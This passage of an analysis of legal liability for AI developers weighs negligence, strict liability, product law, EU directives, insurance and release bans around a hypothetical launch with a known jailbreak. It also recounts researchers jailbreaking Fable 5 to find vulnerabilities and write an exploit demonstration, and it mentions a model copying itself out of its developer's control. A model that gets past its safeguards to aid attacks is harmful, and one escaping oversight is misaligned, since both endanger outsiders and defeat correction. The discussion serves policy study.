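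Victims might struggle to use the clause in any case. Ramakrishnan notes that it is often hard to prove which open model a hacker used, whereas a company that hosts its model can keep logs. This gives developers a perverse incentive to release models openly, which is riskier. Strict liability could strengthen that incentive, because developers would no longer have to worry, as they do under negligence, that a court might find the decision to publish careless.

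In a *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Mackenzie Arnold, then at the Legal Priorities Project, recommended holding developers and some deployers (businesses that put models to use) strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold set no minimum number of victims, so a chemical attack that killed 20 people would fall under this rule but probably not under the Future of Life Institute's.

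Arnold reasoned that liability won't deter criminals who already know they are breaking the law, and that these criminals often can't pay their victims. Courts might also treat the criminal's deliberate act as breaking the causal link between the developer and the harm, which would leave victims with no compensation.

Arnold also recommended strict liability when a model causes harm by acting on its own, for instance by copying itself out of its developer's control or pursuing its own goals. For misuse of stolen or published weights, Arnold asked Congress to consider either strict liability or a duty to keep weights secure. Penalizing developers only when weights are stolen might lead them to publish the weights to avoid the penalty. Three further recommendations would create duties to test models, install safeguards that are hard to remove, and monitor models after release.

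Like the Future of Life Institute, Arnold wanted joint and several liability and limits on contracts that pass a developer's liability to others. Smaller companies that build on a model are often the easiest to sue, but they can do less to make it safe.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would make developers strictly liable when a model does something that would be a tort if a human did it. Victims would have to prove this, and also that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, without suspecting that it will steal people's identities. The bill would not help the victims in the launch example if the attacker used the jailbreak intending the harm that followed.

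### What the developer's knowledge would still affect

Under strict liability, victims would only have to show that the model caused their injury, not that the developer knew about the flaw. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives this as one of the institute's main reasons for the bill, because only a few companies have the evidence about design, training and safety choices. Courts would not have to decide whether a general warning from AISI that more jailbreaks probably exist makes the next one a known flaw, because the developer would pay either way.

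A developer's knowledge would still matter for punitive damages. Under current law, a test report describing the jailbreak could help prove recklessness. Weil's version would not require recklessness, but it would base N on what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had, or should have had, when it trained or deployed the model. A developer whose testers had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks would therefore face a higher estimate than one whose thorough tests had found nothing.

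Ramakrishnan suspects that fault would also continue to affect arguments about causation. It may be unclear, for example, whether a hacker could have carried out an attack without the model. Under strict liability, judges might still accept weaker proof of causation when the developer was obviously careless, without saying so, or they might dismiss more cases, and a victim's lawyer would want the test report either way.

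### Benefits that developers don't collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm but collect only some of the benefits. In the launch example, the company that expected to make $7 million after fixing the jailbreak would cancel the launch because of the $10 million in expected damages. Cancelling would deprive society of a net $47 million if users would have gained another $50 million beyond what they paid, but would avoid a net loss of $3 million if they would have gained nothing extra.

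Weil replies that excusing developers from paying for some of the harm they cause is a badly targeted way to subsidize useful AI, and he would rather subsidize it directly. He also expects liability to stop few worthwhile launches if developers can reduce their models' risks without losing much of the benefit. They would mostly take the precautions and continue, perhaps more slowly.

An English court took a similar view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), reasoning that if a dangerous machine can't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan thinks this puts too much faith in markets. He points to vaccines, some of which liability probably drove off the market even though they did far more good than harm. He also worries that AI companies would neglect consumer chatbots in favour of business customers, who bring less risk of claims over users' mental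 health.

The objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes. A developer strictly liable only for mass deaths or the collapse of a power grid would have little reason to make its model refuse ordinary medical questions. Ramakrishnan considers a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but finds it hard to say which capabilities count. A model that can attack infrastructure unaided might, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. The Future of Life Institute's bill partly avoids this difficulty by also requiring a minimum amount of actual harm.

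His point about models with both good and bad uses still applies. A model that can find software weaknesses may help attackers, but it may help defenders more. Strict liability would charge its developer for the successful attacks without crediting the developer for the attacks the model prevented.

### When the developer can't pay

Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy also applies to the launch example if the company is small enough. Suppose it has only $300 million in assets. It would lose all of them in a $1 billion disaster, so its expected payments are 3% of $300 million without the fix and 1% with it:

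| | Without the fix | With the fix | Saving from the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $9 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Negligence | $9 million | nothing | $9 million |

The fix costs $8 million, so it is worth buying only under a negligence rule. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers would have more influence under that rule, because they could tell executives that good safety practices offer some protection from ruin.

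With these figures, negligence does better than strict liability only for companies with between about $267 million and $400 million. A company with more would buy the fix under either rule, and one with less would buy it under neither. The calculation also assumes that victims can always prove carelessness. At $300 million, they would have to win about 89% of the time for the fix to be worthwhile. If they won three cases out of four, fixing the jailbreak would save the company only $6.75 million, less than the fix costs, so the company would leave it in.

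Richer companies face the same problem when disasters are larger and precautions more expensive. If every figure were a thousand times larger, a developer with $300 billion would have the same reason not to spend $8 billion to prevent a trillion-dollar loss.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's answer is to require developers to insure themselves before they release a potentially dangerous model. A regulator would set the amount of cover based on its estimate of the worst harm the model could do. The developer could launch only if an insurer would sell it that cover at an affordable price, or if investors put up enough money for it to pay claims itself.

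In the launch example, an insurer providing $1 billion of cover would have to charge at least $30 million without the fix and $10 million with it to meet expected claims. Even a developer with $300 million in assets would buy the fix, because it would save $20 million in premiums. Insurance also helps when a company's leaders don't take the danger seriously, because they would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

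But if the insurer can't tell whether the jailbreak has been fixed, it will charge the same premium either way, and the company will have little reason to spend the $8 million. Insurers would therefore need to see test results or run their own tests. Weil says that both insurers and the regulators who set the required cover would depend on better methods of evaluating models.

Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that doesn't expect to owe anyone damages has no liability to insure. In comments on a *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Weil and Arnold criticised the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their risks.

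A more serious limit is the size of the insurance market. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Weil's original paper assumed that developers might be able to insure losses of up to $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that the limit was an open question. He would start with a low figure and raise it if a developer showed it could buy more cover. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes covering losses beyond the insurance market's capacity with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

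Trout (2026) reported in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers had started to exclude AI risks from their policies, while start-ups and a few specialist insurers were entering the market. The Washington think tank CSIS warned in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that businesses using AI could lose cover when they renewed their general liability policies. If nobody will sell developers the required cover, compulsory insurance will prevent those that can't raise the money themselves from releasing models.

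The Future of Life Institute's bill has no insurance requirement, although the institute describes disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Because the bill applies only to catastrophes, it relies on strict liability in the cases where a developer is most likely to go bankrupt. Joint liability would help victims only if a richer developer had also contributed to the model.

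## The case for treating AI models as defective products

Product-defect law falls between negligence and strict liability. Courts judge the product rather than the company's conduct, but the company is liable only if the product was defective. Supporters argue that if a developer releases a model with a known flaw it could have fixed, the model is defective in the same way as a car with faulty brakes. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, made a similar comparison in October 2026. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

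Ramakrishnan regards Catherine Sharkey as probably the most prominent supporter of this approach among scholars. Sharkey argues that a developer's choices about cleaning training data and testing models can support a claim that the product was defective. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, told Axios that existing product and consumer-protection law can meet much of the need while legislators debate new rules.

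An American court first has to accept that the model is a product, and courts have recently disagreed about whether software is one. In 2023 a federal court in California allowed product liability claims over some design features of social media platforms, while a California state court held that such platforms were not products. A Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, and a federal trial court decided the same about chatbots in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

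### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises defects in manufacturing, in design and in warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack, and the maker is liable however careful it was. The jailbreak in the launch example probably doesn't qualify, because every user gets the same model with the same safeguards. Victims could reply that the model departed from its intended design by failing to refuse. But by that reasoning almost any unwanted behaviour would be a manufacturing defect, and developers would face something close to strict liability. A clearer case would be a company that accidentally launched a version with one of its classifiers switched off.

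A design defect affects the whole product line. Under the products volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, victims must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Victims often have to hire engineers to work out what a safer design would have looked like. In the launch example, the company's own engineers have already designed the safer alternative, which is the same model with the $8 million fix. The fix would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so the model is defective without it.

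This is the same arithmetic as the Hand formula, so it gives the same answers as negligence law, but the burden of proof can differ. Under California's standard jury instructions for this kind of claim, victims have to prove that the company made or supplied the product, that they suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. Suppose a fix would have justified its cost if it cut the risk to 1%, but not if it cut the risk only to 2.5%, and nobody can establish which it would have done. The company should lose in California, but the victims should lose in a state that follows the *Restatement*.

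A known flaw with no fix is usually not a design defect under the *Restatement*, because the plaintiff cannot point to a better design. Courts can still find a defect if a product is highly dangerous and has very little social value, but a useful general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify.

### Would a warning be enough?

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. Suppose the company in the launch example leaves the jailbreak unfixed and publishes a notice that "this model can be jailbroken". The notice would be a poor defence to a claim that the design is defective. Under the *Restatement*, a maker that can reasonably remove a danger should generally do so rather than warn people about it. The notice would also barely reduce the risk, because honest users don't need it, it might encourage attackers, and the outsiders who could lose $1 billion would probably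 never see it.

For the same reasons, outsiders would struggle to win a claim that the company should have warned them. They would need to show that a warning would have prevented their losses. Courts often presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, which Ramakrishnan calls the heeding presumption. This presumption may help an injured user, but it would be absurd to presume that a criminal would have heeded a notice about jailbreaks.

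Warnings are more useful when the person at risk can do something about the danger. A developer that knows its agent sometimes carries out unauthorised transactions could tell customers to approve each payment themselves. In the launch example, the company could privately tell banks which kinds of attack the jailbroken model was good at, giving them time to strengthen their defences. Publishing the same details would also help attackers.

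Makers may also have to warn people after a sale. The *Restatement* imposes this duty if the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk and a reasonable seller would give a warning. Courts consider whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, whether those people are probably unaware of the danger and could act on the warning, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Not every state recognises the duty.

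Suppose the company had found its jailbreak two weeks after launch instead of two weeks before. If it hosts the model, it can use its customers' contact details to warn them within a day. If it published the weights, it may not know who downloaded them. But outsiders need the company to patch the model, and American law rarely requires a maker to recall or repair a product unless a government agency orders it to or the maker has already begun a recall. Victims of a hosted model might do better to argue that the company was still supplying it, and so distributed a defective product again each day it offered the unpatched version.

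### The European directive

European law answers several of these questions by statute. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product. Its preamble, included in the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes clear that this includes cloud-based AI systems and that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is no different from a passage in an e-book. That argument would be much weaker for an agent that breaks into a computer system.

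Models already on the EU market stay under the 1985 law, unless an update changes one so much that it counts as a new product. Member states have until 9 December to bring into force the national laws that implement the directive. If a state is late, victims generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

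A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large can expect, not just the buyer. They consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Victims don't have to describe a safer design. A court could therefore find the model in the launch example defective even if the company had no workable fix, although it might consider the lack of a fix when deciding how much safety the public could expect.

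The preamble largely rules out the defence that users were warned, because a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which seems to cover many alignment failures.

Jailbreaks are a harder case. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the preamble's examples are inattentive machine operators and children, and another passage refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a product to be safe in the hands of a determined criminal. Victims could answer that the preamble treats a cybersecurity vulnerability as a possible defect, and that a universal jailbreak is such a vulnerability. The developer might reply that "vulnerability" normally means a weakness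 that lets someone attack the product or its owner, whereas a jailbreak lets someone use the product to attack others.

If the court finds a defect, the attacker's part in the harm won't reduce what the developer owes. Article 13 of the directive prevents courts from lowering a manufacturer's liability because a third party also contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. But courts may reduce the award if the victims were also at fault, for instance by failing to install a security update.

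### Who can claim, and for what

The directive compensates only human beings, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It does not cover property that people use exclusively for work, or data that they use for work at all. Purely financial loss doesn't count by itself, though a victim with a covered injury can also claim the resulting costs, such as lost income. If the attack in the launch example disrupted a country's computer systems, the losses would divide like this:

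| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies because a hospital's equipment fails | Yes |
| Malware destroys a family's photographs | Yes |
| Malware destroys a self-employed accountant's client files | No |
| A shopkeeper loses a week's sales because card payments fail | No |
| A bank spends millions rebuilding its systems | No |

These limits greatly weaken the incentive to fix the jailbreak. If the fix would protect the company from liability, the $8 million is worth spending only if the directive covers more than about $267 million of the $1 billion in harm. If the attack mainly hurt banks and businesses, the directive might cover much less than that, and the company would save money by leaving the jailbreak in, unless another law made it pay.

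AI agents raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. Under the directive, a business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but it is not liable for lost money.

The directive is generous to victims for the losses it does cover. They can also sue the importer or the EU representative of a foreign manufacturer, which matters because many leading developers are American. Companies can't use contracts to limit what they owe the victim, and the preamble also bars national governments from capping it. Victims have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

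### Evidence and the state-of-the-art defence

The directive also helps victims prove their case. Once they have presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. In the launch example, the victims would ask for the test report that described the jailbreak. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume the model was defective.

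Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, courts must presume that it caused the damage. When technical complexity makes a defect or its connection to the damage excessively difficult to prove, victims only have to show that the defect or connection is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as an example of such complexity, and victims need not explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

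Manufacturers have a state-of-the-art defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. A company that knew about a flaw cannot use this defence, even if nobody knew how to fix it, because the defence only covers defects that could not have been discovered. Member states can keep existing laws that deny manufacturers the defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

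For a hosted model, the relevant period includes the time after launch because the developer can still update it. The developer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if the defect was caused by the lack of a safety update within its control. The directive doesn't itself require updates. Prighter's *Recital 31* explains that any such obligation belongs in a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

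### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A companion law would have covered much of the harm that the directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. Because national fault rules sometimes cover financial losses and claims by businesses, the proposal could have helped some victims whom product law excludes.

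The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Victims can still bring fault-based claims, but without the help the proposal would have given them. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation, and van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules, although Stanciuc notes that parts of it are not yet in force. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use a model.

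### Proposals in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would settle whether American law treats AI as a product. Durbin said it would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. To win a claim for careless design, a plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as under the *Restatement*, so the company in the launch example would lose if it skipped the $8 million fix. Unlike the European directive, the bill covers financial injury, but it lists only individuals, groups of individuals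 and attorneys general as plaintiffs. A bank might therefore have no claim, even though the relevant heading refers to harm to businesses.

The bill also makes a developer strictly liable if its product was in an unreasonably dangerous "defective condition" when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. It doesn't define a defective condition, and it applies the alternative-design requirement specifically to claims of careless design. Victims of a known jailbreak with no fix might therefore sue under strict liability, though the developer would argue that the requirement covers any complaint about design, including one brought under strict liability.

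Developers would not have to warn about risks that are obvious to an ordinary user, and many users may already know that models can be jailbroken. For users under 18, courts would presume that a risk was not obvious. If a developer was insolvent, victims could instead sue the business that deployed the model, though this would help only if that business had the money to pay them.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Victims would have four years to sue, according to the National Law Review, and the bill would also apply to harm from before its enactment, which may raise constitutional objections. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and as of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early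 January 2027 unless it passes first.

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and addresses harm caused by AI agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Third parties are the victims in the launch example, and traditional product law serves them least well. The CLAIM Act is a discussion draft, so it is at an even earlier stage than the Senate bill. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March, would also move the law towards product liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

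### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan accepts that classifying models as products may be defensible, but thinks product liability law can only supplement negligence law, mainly because it is limited to sales and commercial distribution.

He imagines a developer that sends a model to a government agency for classified safety tests without proper precautions. A foreign adversary intercepts it and uses it to kill many people. The developer hasn't sold or distributed anything, so product law doesn't apply, but negligence law can. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court similarly held that a laboratory with anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The European directive has the same gap as product law, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service.

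It is less clear whether product law covers models released for free. A developer that publishes a model's weights to promote its other business may be distributing the model commercially, but one with no commercial motive almost certainly isn't. Courts could extend product law to cover both. However, product law makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable, so a hobbyist who built a free app on the model might have to pay for the model's defects. Courts could exempt hobbyists, but Ramakrishnan worries that each exception would make the law less predictable. The European directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but holds a business liable if it builds such software into its own product.

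Ramakrishnan gives an example of internal use in which a company keeps a model for itself and uses it as a sales agent on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. American product law gives the brother no claim, because the company never supplied the model to anyone. The European directive might give him one, since it covers products that a company makes for its own use and puts into commercial service in the EU. But it would not help a corporate victim such as Hugging Face.

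Another objection is that jurors in a product case concentrate on the finished design, when the company's failure may have been in how it tested or supervised the model. Training finds a model's parameters by automated trial and error, so calling a harmful tendency a design choice can be misleading. This is less of a problem when a known flaw has a tested fix that changes the product, because the victims can compare the two versions. If the company in the launch example would have spent its $8 million on a better classifier, the missing fix is plausibly a design defect. If it would have hired staff to review suspicious accounts, the model's design would have been the same, and the victims would need a negligence claim.

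The AI LEAD Act is meant to avoid this difficulty by defining design to include testing, training and unexpected behaviour. But courts would still judge the design as of the time of sale or distribution, so the Act would be awkward to apply to monitoring after launch.

Ramakrishnan's last objection is that product law developed to protect consumers, and courts still tend to judge products from the consumer's point of view. Some states judge a design by whether it is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of fertilizer they said was used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their design claim because they couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can extend this reasoning to tests that weigh risks against benefits, and even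 to negligence claims in the same lawsuit.

AI developers often have to choose between the interests of users and those of outsiders. For example, training an open model to refuse help with making a pandemic virus will also make it less useful to honest biologists. The European test suits such choices better because it depends on what the public can expect. A test based on users' expectations would serve the victims in the launch example poorly, because the fix would mostly benefit strangers, while users would get more refusals.

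## The case for forbidding release until known flaws are fixed

A bar on release, unlike the liability rules, would apply before anyone was harmed. The company in the launch example would have to fix the jailbreak before offering its model to the public.

The main argument for a bar is that payment afterwards often comes too late. Damages don't bring back anyone who died in an attack, and the threat of them does little to deter a company that couldn't pay. Under both negligence and strict liability, the company in the launch example would save money by leaving the jailbreak unfixed if it had less than about $267 million in assets. A bar would work as well on this company as on a rich one, because either would lose the launch.

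Executives at rich companies may also give little weight to a distant lawsuit when they are racing a competitor. A developer that launches without the fix starts earning at once, will probably never owe anything, and may not face a final judgment for years even if its model causes a disaster. Executives would find it harder to ignore a regulator who could stop next week's launch.

In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding safety standards written by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment. It did not specify which flaws should stop a release.

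That choice matters because a simple bar applies no matter what a fix costs. If the $8 million fix only lowered the risk from 3% to 2.5%, negligence law would let the company skip it, but a bar would not. If nobody has a fix, a bar stops the launch. Suppose again that the company expects to earn $15 million and that users would gain another $50 million beyond what they pay. The launch would produce $65 million in benefits and $30 million in expected harm, so blocking it would cost society $35 million. If users would gain nothing beyond what they pay, blocking it would save society $15 million.

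### Europe's rule for ordinary software

The European Union has already adopted a rule of this kind for software and connected devices. Its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions".

Manufacturers have some discretion because they apply the rule using their own risk assessment. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a non-binding document by Commission staff, gives the example of a smartphone whose password check an attacker can bypass only by physically tampering with the phone, perhaps with a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that nobody could reasonably do this in practice and sell the phone anyway. Manufacturers can also consider whether other controls already prevent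 exploitation. An AI developer might therefore argue that its monitoring catches people who use a jailbreak before they can do much with it.

The rule applies when a product is placed on the market, meaning when the manufacturer first supplies it. The Act itself has no grace period for late discoveries, so a company that finds an exploitable vulnerability two weeks before launch has to deal with it before launching. If it finds the same vulnerability two weeks after launch, it can keep selling the product but must address the vulnerability without delay, in a way that depends on the risk. Under the staff document, it can do this with a patch, advice on workarounds or instructions for switching off a feature.

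Software makers release new versions often, so they need to know which ones count as a new product. A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) proposed treating all copies of a version as placed on the market on the day the maker first offers it. A minor update keeps that date, while a substantial modification counts as a new placement. Under that approach, a newly discovered flaw could block a major new version of a model but not a small revision of the old one.

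The Act also lets companies distribute unfinished software that breaks the rules if they label it clearly and distribute it only for as long as testing requires. A developer could probably use this exception to give a flawed model to selected testers, but would have more trouble using it to justify a "preview" that millions of people used for their ordinary work.

Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 companies have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's main security requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover,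 whichever is higher. Authorities can also require a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous product.

### Whether the Act reaches AI models and jailbreaks

Many people use AI models through a website, and the Act fits those models poorly. Its definition of a product covers software, hardware and any "remote data processing" that the maker designed and the product needs in order to work. The Commission's staff say that a standalone online service is not itself a product, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a chatbot offered only through a browser. If the same company distributes a phone app that needs the model to answer questions, the Act probably covers the model as part of the app.

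The result changes again if one company builds the app and another supplies the model. A cloud service counts as part of the app only if the app maker designed it or was responsible for its design. A developer that sells thousands of other businesses access to its model might therefore have no duty under the Act for those sales, although a separate EU directive imposes security duties on larger cloud providers.

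The Act defines software as computer code, so a court would have to decide whether open weights, which are numbers produced by training, qualify. Even if they do, the Act exempts free and open-source software that its maker doesn't earn money from.

A prompt injection attack easily fits the Act's idea of a vulnerability. A jailbreak is harder to classify under both the Act and the product liability directive, because its victims may have no connection to the product.

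The Act's wording gives some support to victims of jailbreaks. Its definition of a cyber threat, taken from an earlier EU law, includes any potential action that could harm information systems, their users or other people. Jailbreaking a model to attack banks seems to fit that definition. The Act also requires products to minimise their own negative impact on services provided by other devices or networks.

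However, most of the Act's requirements protect the product's own data and functions, and a jailbroken model may leak no data and work well for the person using it. The narrower reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, although the broader one is more plausible for a jailbreak that enables cyberattacks than for one that unlocks advice on making a poison.

If a court accepted the broader reading and the model was covered, the company in the launch example could not launch in the EU until it fixed the jailbreak. It would spend the $8 million on the fix, since even the lower of the two maximum fines is larger. The remaining 1% risk would not stop the launch if it came from undiscovered flaws. The company could still launch without the fix in countries with no such rule.

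### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no equivalent law, but in June 2026 its government forced a company to withdraw two models over a jailbreak. An executive order of 2 June had taken a much milder approach, setting up voluntary security reviews of advanced models and a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Companies could give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement.

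On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then reported a way past Fable's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

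*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

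Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave a very different account. It said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Over the next two weeks the company tested other models. It reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models.

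Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so others with access to the Amazon report could check the comparison. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. On the public evidence, the jailbreak added very little to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

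Anthropic nevertheless trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. For part of those 19 days, the partners using Mythos to defend their systems had no access to it either.

### Fixing one jailbreak or all of them

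Anthropic argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied it to everyone. That depends on what officials wanted. Probably no developer could comply if they wanted a model that nobody could jailbreak. But Sacks said they wanted Anthropic to close the one method in the Amazon report, and the company did so in less than three weeks, which is a serious interruption but not a permanent halt.

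But a rule that stopped a launch for every new flaw, however small, could keep a model off the market for as long as testers kept working. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests.

Neither side claims in its account that Anthropic knew about Amazon's method when it launched Fable, so a ban on releasing models with known flaws would probably have allowed the launch. The government used what amounted to a power of recall. A recall is more disruptive than blocking a release because people already rely on the product, and Anthropic said Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people. But without a power of recall, a ban on release would not address a dangerous flaw that someone finds after launch.

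The episode also showed the problems of improvising a power to block models. Just Security's analysis concluded that Commerce had probably relied on a 2018 export control law that lets officials privately tell a company, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. He adds that it is far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

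The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, so some observers suspected that officials had singled it out. A published standard would have made this suspicion easier to check.

Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent statute based on technical facts. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power for models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The disagreement was more about when and how the government should use the power than whether it should have it.

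The government's influence over releases kept growing without a statute. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order against Anthropic and the limited first release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested, effectively amount to licensing.

### California and New York retreat from a ban

Two American states nearly enacted a bar on release. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could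 have sued for penalties and sought a court order against the developer.

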